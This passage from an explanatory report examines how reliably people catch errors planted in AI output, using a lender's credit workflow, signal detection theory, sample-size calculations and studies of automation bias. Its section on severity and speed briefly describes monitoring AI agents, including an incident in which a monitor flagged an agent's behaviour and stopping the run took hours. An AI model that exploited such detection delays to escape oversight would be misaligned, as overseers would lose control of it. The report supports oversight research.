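threshold = −½ × [z(c) + z(f)]

Here z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For 75%, z is 0.67, and for 10% it is −1.28. The lender's d′ is about 2.0, so the centres of the two curves are about two standard deviations apart. Its threshold is about 0.3, where a positive value means reviewers lean towards accepting outputs and a negative value means they lean towards flagging them.

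If sensitivity stays the same and only the threshold moves, the model predicts these results for 1,000 outputs, 20 of which are wrong:

| When reviewers flag an output | Catch rate | False alarm rate | Errors caught | False alarms | Errors escaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only on strong evidence | 46% | 2% | 9 | 20 | 11 |
| As in the test | 75% | 10% | 15 | 98 | 5 |
| On slight suspicion | 90% | 25% | 18 | 245 | 2 |

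If a training course raises the catch rate from 75% to 90% but also raises the false alarm rate from 10% to 25%, it has only made reviewers more suspicious. In a set of 20 errors and 980 correct figures, they would catch three more errors and raise 147 more false alarms, so the change is worth making only if a missed error does more than 49 times as much harm as a false alarm. A tenfold error in debt could easily do that much more harm than the loss of the half-hour an analyst spends rechecking a correct figure, but an error in a company's founding date would not.

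Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, observed a shift of this kind in AI reviewers. They asked five AI models to accept or reject restaurant recommendations, some of which contained a planted error, and varied how thorough a self-check each recommendation described. When the evidence didn't identify which restaurant each customer review was about, the models caught about 99% of errors with no self-check described and 100% with a detailed one, but their false alarm rate rose from 39% to 60%. Overall accuracy fell from 80% to 70%, but d′, which measures how well the models told right from wrong, didn't fall. Their threshold moved from −0.94 to −1.59.

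The rise in false alarms is firmer evidence than the steady d′. Because z(100%) is infinite, the researchers had to adjust catch rates near 100% before calculating d′, and the result depends heavily on the adjustment. By their figures, the shift makes the detailed account worthwhile only if a missed error is about 15 times as bad as a false alarm.

People's thresholds can also shift unnoticed. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues that measuring people's accuracy, or how often they agree with an AI system, doesn't show whether the system's design changes how much evidence they require. The lender should therefore record false alarms as well as catches at each step. A single d′ for the whole workflow combines the program and both readers, so it can't show which of them now needs less evidence to flag an error.

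### How many errors to plant

The number depends on how precise the answer has to be. Anglin calculates how many cases a test needs for a 95% interval of a given width:

| Expected catch rate | Within 10 points | Within 5 points | Within 2.5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 70 | 285 | 1,149 |
| 90% | 40 | 145 | 562 |
| 95% | 31 | 93 | 314 |

These are numbers of planted errors, not outputs. Halving the margin takes up to about four times as many errors. With sixty errors, the lender can estimate that it misses roughly a quarter, give or take 11 percentage points, which may be enough to decide that the review process needs work.

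Later steps need a larger test because fewer errors reach them. To measure the second readers' conditional catch rate to within 10 points, the lender needs about 78 errors to reach them. Only 35% did in the example, so the controllers would have to plant about 223 at the start. Planting extra errors just before the second reading would take less work, but it would measure how well second readers catch errors the analyst hasn't reviewed, including easy ones the analyst would normally have removed.

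Showing that a change has helped takes even more planted errors. If the lender hopes a new checklist will reduce the miss rate from 25% to 15%, it needs about 250 planted errors before the change and 250 after to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual 5% significance level.

For very low miss rates, the margin of error should be set relative to the rate, as *Binomial confidence intervals for rare events* (2021) argues. A margin of 5 percentage points is useless when the miss rate is 1%. Estimating a miss rate of 1% to within half its value would take about 1,500 planted errors.

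Sometimes the lender only wants to show that the miss rate is below some limit. If the true miss rate is *m*, the chance of seeing no misses in *n* independent trials is (1 − m)ⁿ. The highest miss rate that remains plausible is the one at which this chance falls to 5%:

m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* derives this formula for small medical studies in which no patient suffers the harm the researchers are looking for. For 30 trials without a miss, it gives an upper limit of 9.5%. *Missing data as data* credits Hanley and Lippman-Hand with a quicker approximation, the *rule of three*. After *n* trials without an event, the upper limit is about 3/n, or 10% for 30 trials. A team that catches all 30 planted errors could still be missing almost one error in ten.

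To show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 1%, the lender needs reviewers to catch every error in 299 trials, the smallest n for which 0.99ⁿ is no more than 0.05. Even if the true miss rate were only 0.5%, they would have a 22% chance of catching all 299. If the lender planned from the start to allow one miss, it would need 473 trials. It can't plan for 299, find one miss and then add trials until the result looks better, because the calculation assumes that it fixed the number of trials in advance.

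Few teams that review written assessments can plant 299 errors. A small team can still expose a serious weakness with 30 trials, but that is too few to support a claim that errors almost never get through.

### When the same reviewers see many errors

All these calculations assume that each planted error provides independent evidence. Ten errors given to one analyst don't, because how careful that analyst is affects the chance of catching every one of them.

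The *intraclass correlation*, ρ, measures how strongly results cluster in this way. It is the share of the total variation in results that comes from differences between reviewers. At 0, reviewers are interchangeable. At 1, each reviewer catches everything or nothing, so a second error given to the same person adds no information. If each reviewer sees *b* errors, the variance of the estimated rate grows by a factor called the *design effect*:

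design effect = 1 + ρ(b − 1)

Suppose six analysts each handle ten of the lender's 60 planted errors, and ρ is 0.2. The design effect is 1 + 0.2 × 9 = 2.8, so the *effective sample size* is 60/2.8, or about 21. If ρ were 1, the effective sample size would be six.

With an effective sample of 21, the Wilson interval for the 25% miss rate widens from 16–37% to about 12–46%. This is still too narrow, because six analysts are a small sample of the people who might do this work. Anglin further corrects for this by multiplying the effective sample by (1.96/t)², where t comes from Student's t distribution with degrees of freedom equal to the number of reviewers minus one. For six analysts, t is 2.57, which reduces the effective sample to about 12 and widens the interval to 9–53%.

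Anglin tested these corrections in simulations. With 20 people contributing about 30 texts each, 95% intervals adjusted only for the effective sample size included the true rate 93.0% of the time, and the further correction raised this to 94.7%.

The lender can get more information from the same number of errors by spreading them over more people. Giving twenty analysts three errors each would result in a design effect of 1.4 and an effective sample of about 43. If the lender has only six analysts and wants to know only about those six, the differences between them matter less, because it isn't generalising to anyone else. It still couldn't assume the rate would hold after two of them left.

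Results can cluster around documents and errors too. Ten errors in one confusing company report are not independent trials, and neither are ten analysts' reviews of the same error. Bowyer and colleagues simulated test questions grouped by passage and found that the common correction for clustering also fails in small samples. They recommend a Bayesian model that represents the groups directly. For a small lender, planting one error per document and using each error only once is simpler.

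### Estimating the natural errors that remain

The lender can apply Harlan Mills's error seeding to its own drafts. Suppose the controllers plant 20 errors in a batch of drafts that nobody has verified. Reviewers find 15 of them and also find 30 natural errors. If planted and natural errors are equally easy to find, the 30 are 75% of all the natural errors in the batch:

total natural errors = 30 / (15/20) = 40

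natural errors remaining = 40 − 30 = 10

The estimated total depends heavily on the assumption that planted and natural errors are equally easy to find. If *k* is the catch rate for natural errors divided by the catch rate for planted ones, the total is 30 / (k × 0.75). If natural errors are half as easy to find, k is 0.5, reviewers have found only 37.5% of them, and the total is 80. With the same test results, that leaves 50 errors in the drafts instead of 10.

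Chance adds more uncertainty. If reviewers catch 15 of 20 planted errors, the Wilson interval for the catch rate is 53% to 89%, so even if the planted and real errors are equally hard to find, between 4 and 26 real errors could plausibly remain. The estimate is more useful as a warning than as a count. The lender should reread the drafts before releasing them if the estimate is 50 remaining errors, but an estimate of zero may only mean that the planted errors were too easy.

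The lender can estimate *k* by asking specialists to audit a random sample of the batch after the reviewers have finished. If reviewers found 12 natural errors in the sample and the specialists find another 12, the reviewers' catch rate for natural errors was at most 50%, because the specialists may have missed some too. Dividing 50% by the 75% catch rate for planted errors gives a *k* of about 0.67. The lender could then apply this *k* to the rest of the batch, although 24 errors are too few to estimate *k* precisely.

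### Severity, speed and repair

A 25% miss rate could mean that reviewers missed 15 trivial errors or 15 disastrous ones. A *severity-weighted miss rate* is the total weight of the missed errors divided by the total weight of all planted errors, where each error is weighted by the harm it could do.

Suppose the lender's 60 errors consist of 40 minor ones with a weight of 1, 15 serious ones with a weight of 5, and 5 critical ones with a weight of 20, for a total weight of 215. If reviewers miss 15 errors, of which 12 are minor, 2 serious and 1 critical, the weighted miss rate is 42/215, or 20%. If the 15 missed errors are instead 6 minor, 6 serious and 3 critical, the rate is 96/215, or 45%.

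The weights are a matter of judgement, so the lender should choose them before the test and report the counts for each class alongside the weighted rate. A few errors can dominate the result. Missing one more critical error raises the weighted rate by nine points, and the Wilson interval doesn't account for this because it gives every error the same weight.

How quickly reviewers catch an error matters too, because other people may use a wrong figure in the meantime. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes that AI companies record whether they discover a defect during review, after review but before use, or only once the work is in use. Companies would also report the share of defective outputs and the time until discovery, broken down by severity. Pistillo and colleagues divide the delay further, into the time until a monitor flags a problem, until a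 person reviews the flag, and until somebody fixes the problem. In an OpenAI incident they cite, most of the delay came after detection. A monitor flagged an AI agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, but the company took another 2.5 hours to stop the run.

An average detection time can mislead because it leaves out errors that nobody detects. Suppose the automated check catches its 21 errors on the day the controllers plant them, the analysts catch their 18 two days later, and the second readers catch their 6 after five days. The average for the 45 caught errors is about a day and a half, which sounds fast. The share still undetected is more informative: 65% after the automated check, 35% after two days, and 25% after five.

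If reviewers enter the correct figure for 36 of the 45 errors they catch, the repair rate is 80%. The committee would then receive wrong figures in 1 − 0.75 × 0.80 = 40% of the outputs that contained planted errors.

Reviewers can also introduce errors. Suppose they flagged 14 of the 140 correct outputs and, in two of those, replaced the right figure with a wrong one. At the same rates, reviewers of 1,000 real outputs with 20 natural errors would repair 12 errors, leave 8, and spoil about 14 of the 980 correct outputs. The committee would receive 22 wrong figures, two more than the model produced. Two spoiled outputs are too few for a firm estimate, and the true rate could be anywhere from about 4 to 50 per 1,000. Still, the lender can tell whether its reviewers remove more errors than they add only if it also checks what they do to correct outputs.

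## How often do people catch errors planted in AI output, and what changes the rate?

Researchers have tested doctors, teachers and paid online workers with errors planted in AI output, or in output they presented as an AI's. The online workers caught 82% of one simple kind of error, while inexperienced radiologists reached the right answer in only 20% of cases where the suggested answer was wrong. Each participant reviewed the output alone, so these results can be compared with the catch rate of the lender's analyst, but not with that of the whole workflow.

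### Doctors reading drafts and suggestions

Hunter and colleagues' main example of a reliance drill was a doctor checking AI-drafted replies to patients. Biro and colleagues published a simulation of much the same task in 2025. Twenty primary care physicians in the Baltimore-Washington area each handled 18 patient messages with AI drafts, four of which contained errors, and could edit a draft before "sending" it. Each error got past at least 13 of the 20, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, a summary for clinicians. On average, the physicians missed two thirds of the errors, and only one dealt with all four. Even so, 90% agreed that the drafts were trustworthy.

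An error counted as missed if it was still in the reply the physician sent, so the miss rate of about 67% doesn't separate failing to notice an error from failing to fix it. Physicians sent 35% to 45% of the erroneous drafts without any edit, according to epocrates, a medical reference service. In at least a fifth of cases, then, they must have edited the draft but left the error in. Those edits would have looked like active review in an override log.

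Four errors are too few to represent everything that can go wrong in a reply to a patient. The simulation measured how many errors got past the doctors, but it had no group of doctors who wrote their own replies, so it can't show whether doctors would have made fewer mistakes without the drafts.

Dratsch and colleagues tested 27 radiologists on 50 mammograms. The radiologists rated each image on a standard scale, next to a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the product seem credible, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, gives the share of mammograms they rated correctly:

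| Radiologists' experience | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference when the suggestion was correct, but when it was wrong, the most experienced radiologists were more than twice as likely as the least experienced to get the rating right. An organisation that checks its reviewers only on ordinary work, where most AI output is right, could easily overlook this difference. Even the most experienced group got most ratings wrong after a wrong suggestion.

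*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial that Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues ran in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. They gave 44 physicians 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. The physicians had all completed a 20-hour course on AI, which included how to evaluate its output critically. They could consult or ignore recommendations from OpenAI's ChatGPT-4o, and they could also use their usual reference works. Half the physicians received unaltered recommendations, while the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

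Reviewers scored each physician's reasoning without knowing which group the physician was in. The average score was 84.9% for physicians given unaltered recommendations and 73.3% for those given flawed ones. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% interval 8 to 20). The physicians' first choice of diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with unaltered recommendations and 76.1% with flawed ones.

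The 14-point difference is an average over all six cases, half of which had no planted error. If the errors affected only the cases that contained them, scores on those cases fell by about 28 points. The effect on physicians who read the bad advice may have been larger, because only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician. But the trial doesn't give a catch rate, because a physician could get a case right either by spotting the error or by never opening the recommendation.

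### Figures taken from company reports

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) ran the largest experiment, which is also the closest to the lender's workflow. In *Bias in the Loop*, 2,784 people checked greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Each screen showed a table from a report, a value for one year and one emissions category, and the rules for deciding which values count. Participants accepted the value or flagged it as wrong. The researchers had written the values themselves, imitating errors they had seen language models make in earlier work.

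Everybody checked ten tables. The first three values were either all correct or all wrong, depending on the group, and the researchers scored only the remaining seven, four of which were wrong. How well participants did depended heavily on the type of item:

| Value shown | Handled correctly |
|---|---|
| A garbled number, such as one with two digits swapped | 82% |
| A number from the wrong year or category | 77% |
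| A number that breaks the rules for what counts | 31% |
| A correct number that looks wrong without specialist knowledge | 21% |

The first three rows are catch rates. The second row covers two types of error, so the average catch rate is about 67% if each of the four wrong tables contained a different type. The last row comes from a single table, where 79% of participants flagged a correct value. To judge that value, participants had to know the difference between two ways of counting emissions from purchased electricity.

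Participants had the evidence they needed on the screen, which was enough for most of them to spot a swapped digit but not a misapplied definition. The lender's analysts could have the same difficulty with definitions. They need only the company report to tell 42 million from 420 million, but they must also understand accounting rules to decide whether a lease counts as debt.

Overall, participants judged about 66% to 68% of the values correctly. Flagging every value without reading it would have scored 57%, because four of the seven were wrong. Review time did not indicate whether participants had noticed an error. They spent an average of 54 seconds on wrong values and 55 on correct ones, and they took equally long whether their answers were right or wrong. This supports the earlier doubts about using review times as evidence of careful checking.

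Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did. A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants answered a survey on AI and automation. Those with less favourable views missed fewer errors and were more accurate overall. They also flagged more correct values as errors, so part of their advantage came from flagging more readily, which raises accuracy when most values are wrong. Beck and colleagues didn't assign these attitudes, so something else about the sceptics could explain the difference.

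The researchers randomly assigned half the participants to only mark values as wrong and the other half to also enter the correct ones. The second group flagged fewer values and missed more errors. The researchers emphasise this result in their abstract, but the second group also raised fewer false alarms. Its accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66%, though the two groups were about equal after adjustment for participants' characteristics. The extra work seems to have raised people's threshold for flagging a value without making them much better or worse at telling correct values from wrong ones.

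A bonus for the most accurate 10% made no consistent difference. The bonus was only £0.75, on top of a payment of £1.95, so this result is weak evidence of what a bank could achieve with bonuses or promotions.

Beck and colleagues had no group that extracted the figures without AI suggestions, and ten tables may be too few for fatigue to appear. Their participants were crowd workers, and the researchers wonder whether loan officers would behave the same way if rejecting an AI credit recommendation meant extra paperwork. None of the experiments described so far tested auditors, lawyers, code reviewers or intelligence analysts in their own work. These professionals know their subjects better than crowd workers do, but the radiologists' results are a reason not to assume that this knowledge will be enough.

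### Would wrong advice from a person mislead too?

The usual explanation for these misses is automation bias, which psychologists first described in aviation. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* divides the resulting mistakes into commission errors, in which a person follows wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it, and omission errors, in which a person fails to act because the system didn't prompt them to. For example, an analyst makes a commission error by accepting a debt of 42 million with the company report open, and an omission error by never looking for the auditor's warning because the draft doesn't mention one.

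Blaming a miss on automation bias requires a comparison with people working without the AI. The Biro simulation had no comparison group. Qazi's trial and the mammogram experiment compared wrong AI advice with correct AI advice, so part of the gap they found may be the benefit of good advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, describes a simulation with 223 healthcare professionals that did have a baseline. Correct AI advice made an accurate decision far more likely, while incorrect advice pushed accuracy significantly below the baseline.

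Another objection, from Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu, is that wrong advice from a person would also mislead. If they are right, the doctors' mistakes may have little to do with automation and instead reflect how people treat any confident suggestion. Testing this requires giving people identical wrong advice, telling some that it came from an AI and others that it came from a human.

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, ran a planted-error test with 1,339 Greek teachers. Each teacher saw one piece of student work with five answers, a list stating which were correct, and a suggested score of 5 out of 10, then gave their own score. The researchers told some teachers that the suggested score came from a colleague and others that it came from an algorithm. The suggested score was too low in the harsh version, where four answers were correct and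 the work deserved 8, and too high in the lenient version, where only one was correct and the work deserved 2.

A teacher who accepted the suggested 5 would be three points off in either version. In the harsh version, teachers who thought a colleague had given the score were off by an average of 1.4 points, and those who thought an algorithm had given it were off by 1.6. After adjustment for differences between the teachers, the AI label increased the average error by 0.3 points, or 22%. In the lenient version, the label made no statistically significant difference.

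These results support much of the objection. Teachers who saw a wrong score from a colleague still missed the right score by a wide margin, and the AI label added fairly little to the error in one version. Even with the human label, the lenient version led to larger errors, averaging 1.93 points according to Silicon Canals, a news site. But nobody marked the work without a suggested score, so the experiment can't show how much of the error came from the suggestion. Generous markers would give high scores anyway, putting them closer to 8 in the harsh version and further from 2 in the lenient one.

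The objection also doesn't make the errors less harmful. A false debt figure is equally dangerous whether the analyst trusts it because an AI wrote it or because somebody already filled in the box. The cause matters more when the lender chooses a remedy. If people defer to any earlier answer, replacing the AI draft with a junior colleague's won't help much, but having the analyst work out the figure before seeing the draft might.

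It isn't clear why the teachers deferred more to a harsh algorithm. Goulas and colleagues attribute over half of the effect to how able and responsible teachers thought the algorithm was. However, teachers answered those questions after choosing their score, so some may have been justifying a choice they had already made. In an interview for Dolan's (2026) *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*, Megalokonomou said that teachers rated the AI as less fair and less competent than a colleague. This distrust didn't stop them deferring to it, so an organisation can't rely on its staff being generally sceptical. The effect was strongest among younger, highly educated and technologically confident teachers, which fits Beck's finding that people who like AI miss more of its errors.

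The direction of an error can also affect whether reviewers catch it. If the lender's analysts see strict assessments as rigorous, they may let through figures that make a borrower look too risky. The controllers should therefore plant errors in both directions and report a separate catch rate for each.

Other evidence suggests that experts sometimes trust AI too little. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found that professional radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight, and that access to the predictions didn't improve their performance on average. This is hard to reconcile with automation bias as a general rule, although the same person can ignore good advice in some cases and follow bad advice in others. Horowitz and Kahn, cited by Beck and colleagues, studied national-security decisions and found that people's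 distrust of algorithms varied with their knowledge of AI and the difficulty of the task.

Agarwal and colleagues also found that radiologists treated their own information and the AI's prediction as statistically independent. An analyst could make the same mistake with an ambiguous table. If the analyst and the model both read "total borrowings" as including leases, their agreement may feel like confirmation, even though both relied on the same unclear heading.

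### Rare errors and heavy workloads

Wrong outputs were much more common in these experiments than they would be in most ordinary work:

| Reviewers | Wrong outputs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians checking replies to patients | 4 of 18 | 22% |
| Radiologists, after the first ten mammograms | 12 of 40 | 30% |
| Physicians with flawed ChatGPT advice | 3 of 6 | 50% |
| Online workers, scored tables | 4 of 7 | 57% |
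| Teachers | 1 of 1 | 100% |

If the lender's model is wrong in 2% of outputs, an analyst may accept dozens in a row before seeing an error. Experiments on visual search suggest that people will catch a smaller share of errors when errors are this rare. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had participants look for targets in simulated baggage images. Participants missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Later work by Wolfe's group suggests that rarity mainly makes people require more evidence before they report a target, and has less effect on how well they can recognise one.

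These percentages don't transfer to credit assessments, because reading one is different from searching an X-ray. The same mechanism plausibly affects credit analysts, though, since an analyst who has found nothing wrong for weeks has good reason to expect the next draft to be fine. In the earlier signal detection example, greater reluctance to flag errors was enough by itself to cut the catch rate from 75% to 46%. That reluctance also reduces false alarms, so the change may draw no complaints.

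If the controllers plant errors in 2% of outputs, they need 3,000 outputs to plant 60. At 10% they need only 600, but analysts may become more alert. One solution is to run most of the test at 10% and a smaller part at 2%. If the catch rates differ a lot, the lender shouldn't use the higher catch rate to estimate how many natural errors it releases.

Heavy workloads probably make people miss more errors. Beck and colleagues cite a study by Rastogi and colleagues (2022) in which people stuck more closely to an AI's suggestion when they had less time to decide. Participants in the planted-error experiments had fairly generous amounts of time compared with people in a busy office. Qazi's physicians had an average of 12.5 minutes per case, and the online workers had only ten tables to check. The online workers still sped up, averaging 71 seconds per table on the first three and 48 on the rest.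 Either practice or flagging attention could explain this.

The lender can study the effect of workload without a separate experiment if the controllers record how many drafts each analyst had waiting when a planted error arrived. The controllers should plan in advance to spread easy and hard errors evenly across quiet and busy weeks. Otherwise the busy weeks may contain more of the hard errors, and the lender would mistake the effect of difficulty for an effect of workload.

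### Effort, sources and the order of judgement

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more to an AI as its output becomes harder to verify independently. If an analyst has to request a company report from another department to check a draft, the lender may be able to raise its catch rate by attaching the report. Linking each figure to the right page would make checking easier still, although a link to the wrong page could make an error look supported.

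Acting on a suspicion also takes effort. Beck and colleagues suggest that when flagging errors creates extra work, one group should judge whether the values are correct and another should supply the corrections. The lender could let analysts question a figure with one click and send it to a colleague to resolve. That would probably increase both catches and false alarms, so somebody needs time to deal with them.

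A reviewer who already knows what the output should contain has a considerable advantage. *For the record*, a review of software that writes clinical notes, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. These errors occurred naturally rather than being planted, and reviewers could compare a written transcript with what was said. Even here, omissions may be harder to identify than wrong statements. An analyst who wasn't present when the borrower's accountants prepared the figures has no memory of the work to check them against.

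Seeing contrary evidence doesn't always lead people to use it. Aranzazu Viñas and colleagues studied doctors who received an AI's wrong classifications of patients' sensitivity to a treatment. In one experiment, patients recovered at the same rate with and without the treatment. DHInsights, a digital health publication, reports that the doctors saw this evidence but still failed to recognise that the treatment did nothing. They did no better than lay people had in an earlier study. An analyst checking AI output may likewise see the right evidence and still draw the wrong conclusion.

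Another possible remedy is for reviewers to form a judgement before seeing the AI's answer, so that they have something to compare it with. The blind second examinations at Houston's crime laboratory work on this principle. In the teacher experiment, by contrast, everyone saw the suggested score before choosing their own, and their scores tended to cluster around it.

Starting from an AI draft may also make reviewers' mistakes more alike. Beck and colleagues cite a 2010 study by Fort and Sagot, who found that people correcting a machine's labels made more systematic errors, while people labelling from scratch made more random ones. Two reviewers who start from the same draft can therefore agree on a wrong answer. This weakens the protection the lender expects from its second reader and makes agreement between the two a poor measure of quality.

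Having analysts do the whole assessment before they see the draft would use up most of the time the AI saves. It would be quicker to have them first record only a few figures that could determine the loan decision, such as total debt and annual earnings, directly from the company report. The program can then show the model's figures and highlight any differences. This would catch a misread debt figure if the analyst reads it correctly, but not an invented market study elsewhere in the draft. The analyst must also still decide which figure is right, and someone who gives AI predictions too little weight, as Agarwal's radiologists did, may reject a correct one.

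The lender can test this by randomly assigning planted errors to analysts working in each order. It should also give both groups verified drafts, because the new order might lead to more unnecessary changes.

### Practice with failures

General training about AI doesn't always protect people from bad AI advice. Every physician in Qazi's trial had taken a 20-hour course on AI, and flawed recommendations still lowered their scores. The trial can't show whether untrained physicians would have done worse, because it included none.

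Encountering specific mistakes could help people more than a general warning. The evidence is mixed, perhaps because the effect depends on whether people learn that what they saw was wrong. In Beck's experiment, participants who saw three wrong values at the start did no better on the next seven tables than participants who saw three correct ones. Nobody told the first group that the values were wrong, so those who had accepted them had no reason to change their approach.

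In 2008, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey tested the effect of practice more directly with 24 people who operated a simulated industrial process using an automated aid that diagnosed faults. Participants who had experienced failures of the aid during training later checked its advice more thoroughly than those who hadn't. The result is encouraging, but people can check thoroughly and still miss an error, and this was a small laboratory experiment.

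Seeing a system fail can also make people too reluctant to use it. Beck and colleagues cite research by Dietvorst and colleagues in which people avoided an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even though it did better than human forecasters overall. The order in which people see a system's strengths and weaknesses may matter too. In a 2021 study by Nourani and colleagues, which Beck's team also cites, people relied more on a system and made more errors when they saw its strengths first. The mammogram experiment began with ten correct suggestions to encourage similar reliance.

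A useful exercise would therefore include both correct and wrong outputs, tell people each time whether the output was correct, and show them which check would have settled the question. Medical schools have begun to develop such exercises. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot where second-year medical students attended a lecture on AI's capabilities and limits, then worked on diagnosis with a chatbot. According to Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, Megalokonomou's team is preparing oversight training that will show teachers how and when their judgement is likely to go wrong.

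The lender should test its training with types of error that the analysts haven't practised on. It should repeat the test some months later, since the gains from the BMJ's training for peer reviewers were short-lived.

### Accuracy cues and general suspicion

Another approach is to tell reviewers which outputs deserve more attention. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this in a second trial, reported in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Seventy-two AI-trained physicians assessed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. The control group saw only the recommendations. The other group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a rating of each recommendation, with a coloured traffic light. The rating was the average of scores from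 three language models of different families.

The group with the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). The interval excludes zero but includes effects too small to matter much in practice. The gain can't be read as recovering about half of the 14 points lost in the earlier trial, because the second trial used a different model and had no group with error-free recommendations.

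The abstract gives one average for all six cases, without separate results for the correct and the erroneous recommendations. The cues may have helped physicians recognise the errors, or they may have made physicians suspicious of everything. Both can produce the same average when half the recommendations are wrong, but they have very different consequences when errors are rare. Two invented patterns illustrate this:

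| Change in score | Wrong recommendations | Correct recommendations | Average with 50% wrong | Average with 2% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better detection | +15.2 | 0 | +7.6 | +0.3 |
| General suspicion | +25.2 | −10 | +7.6 | −9.3 |

In the second pattern, physicians gain more when the recommendations are wrong but lose ten points when they are correct, because they reject some good advice. Both patterns would score equally well in the trial. In a hospital where 2% of recommendations are wrong, the second pattern would make diagnoses considerably worse on average, though it could still be worthwhile if the errors it prevented were much more dangerous than the ones it caused.

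The traffic light gives some reason to expect better detection because it varies from case to case. If it turns red more often for wrong recommendations than for correct ones, it gives physicians new information about where to look. The benchmark score is the same for every case, so it can only change how much physicians trust the model in general. Because the group received both cues together, the trial can't separate their effects.

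Explanations are a less promising cue. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explaining an AI's output doesn't consistently reduce automation bias and can increase trust in wrong recommendations. A fluent explanation of why a borrower's debt is low may make the figure more convincing without giving the analyst independent evidence about it.

A traffic light based on three other language models is an AI reviewer that gives its verdict to a person, so the physicians' improvement may depend more on the quality of those models than on any change in the physicians' vigilance. If the lender introduces such a light, its controllers should plant some errors that the other models miss and record how often analysts catch them in drafts given a green light. Analysts who trust the light may check those drafts less carefully, in which case they would catch more of the errors that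 AI models can recognise but miss more of the others.

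## Can review detect a model that is wrong in the same way everywhere?

Reviewers who check one draft at a time are unlikely to find a fault that affects every draft. If the lender's model leaves leases out of debt, an analyst who checks a new draft against earlier ones won't discover the error that way, because the earlier drafts leave them out too.

After some months, analysts may come to think low debt is normal for these companies, and new analysts who learn the job from past assessments will start with that belief. The greenhouse gas experiment showed that a run of errors doesn't necessarily put people on guard.

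Reviewers can't detect some faults from a single output. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* cites evidence that even language models trained on clinical notes often favour majority groups in their predictions. A doctor who sees a low risk score for one patient can't tell whether the model would have scored a similar patient from another group differently. Detecting that bias requires comparing the model's scores across many patients.

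### A bias of 4%

Suppose the lender's model also estimates the value of the property that borrowers pledge as security. Its estimates are 4% too high on average, and their random error follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10%. Analysts know the market well enough to flag any estimate that is more than 20% too high or too low, but they never flag a smaller error.

Without the bias, they would flag 4.6% of estimates, the share that falls more than two standard deviations from the truth. With the bias, random error of only 16% is enough to make an estimate 20% too high, while it takes 24% to make one 20% too low:

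share flagged as too high = P(Z > 1.6) = 5.5%

share flagged as too low = P(Z < −2.4) = 0.8%

The total flag rate rises from 4.6% to 6.3%. In a month with 200 estimates, analysts raise about 13 flags instead of 9. A manager would hardly notice the difference, because chance alone often moves the number by three. Even if the lender knew its normal flag rate exactly, it would need about 1,200 estimates to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise at the usual 5% significance level.

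Even if analysts replace every flagged estimate with the true value, the full set is still 2.9% too high on average, because most of the bias is in estimates that nobody flags.

A 4% overvaluation rarely matters for a single loan, but it matters for the whole portfolio. Random errors largely cancel out, so across 1,000 similar properties they shift the average by only about 0.3%. A shared bias doesn't cancel out, so if the properties are really worth 10 billion, the lender believes it has 400 million more in security than it does.

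Comparing the estimates with independently established values reveals the bias much faster. The lender picks 100 estimates at random and calculates the average difference from the true values. The standard error, which measures how far chance typically moves such an average, is

10% / √100 = 1%

An average difference of 4% is four standard errors from zero, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about once in 16,000 samples. The 95% interval runs from about 2% to 6%, so the lender also learns roughly how large the bias is. The lender would need about 50 comparisons for an 80% chance of detecting the bias, compared with 1,200 if it only counted flags.

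Independent values aren't perfect in practice. If surveyors' valuations also have a random error of 10%, the standard error rises to 1.4% and the bias is only 2.8 standard errors from zero. A bias that surveyors share with the model is worse, because the average difference could be zero if both rely on the same inflated asking prices.

The flags become more useful if analysts record whether each flagged estimate is too high or too low. With the bias, 87% of flags are for estimates that are too high, compared with half without it. A dozen flags, from about 190 estimates, would give the lender an 80% chance of noticing the imbalance, with almost no extra work. But this works only while analysts judge property values independently of the model. If they get used to the model and their expectations also rise by 4%, the flag rate falls back to 4.6%, the flags split evenly again, and the bias can't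 be detected from the records.

### Replacing the whole model

The controllers can test whether anyone would discover such a fault by running a reliance drill on the whole team. They replace the model in a shadow copy of the workflow with one that has a known fault, then see whether anyone works out that the model itself is wrong.

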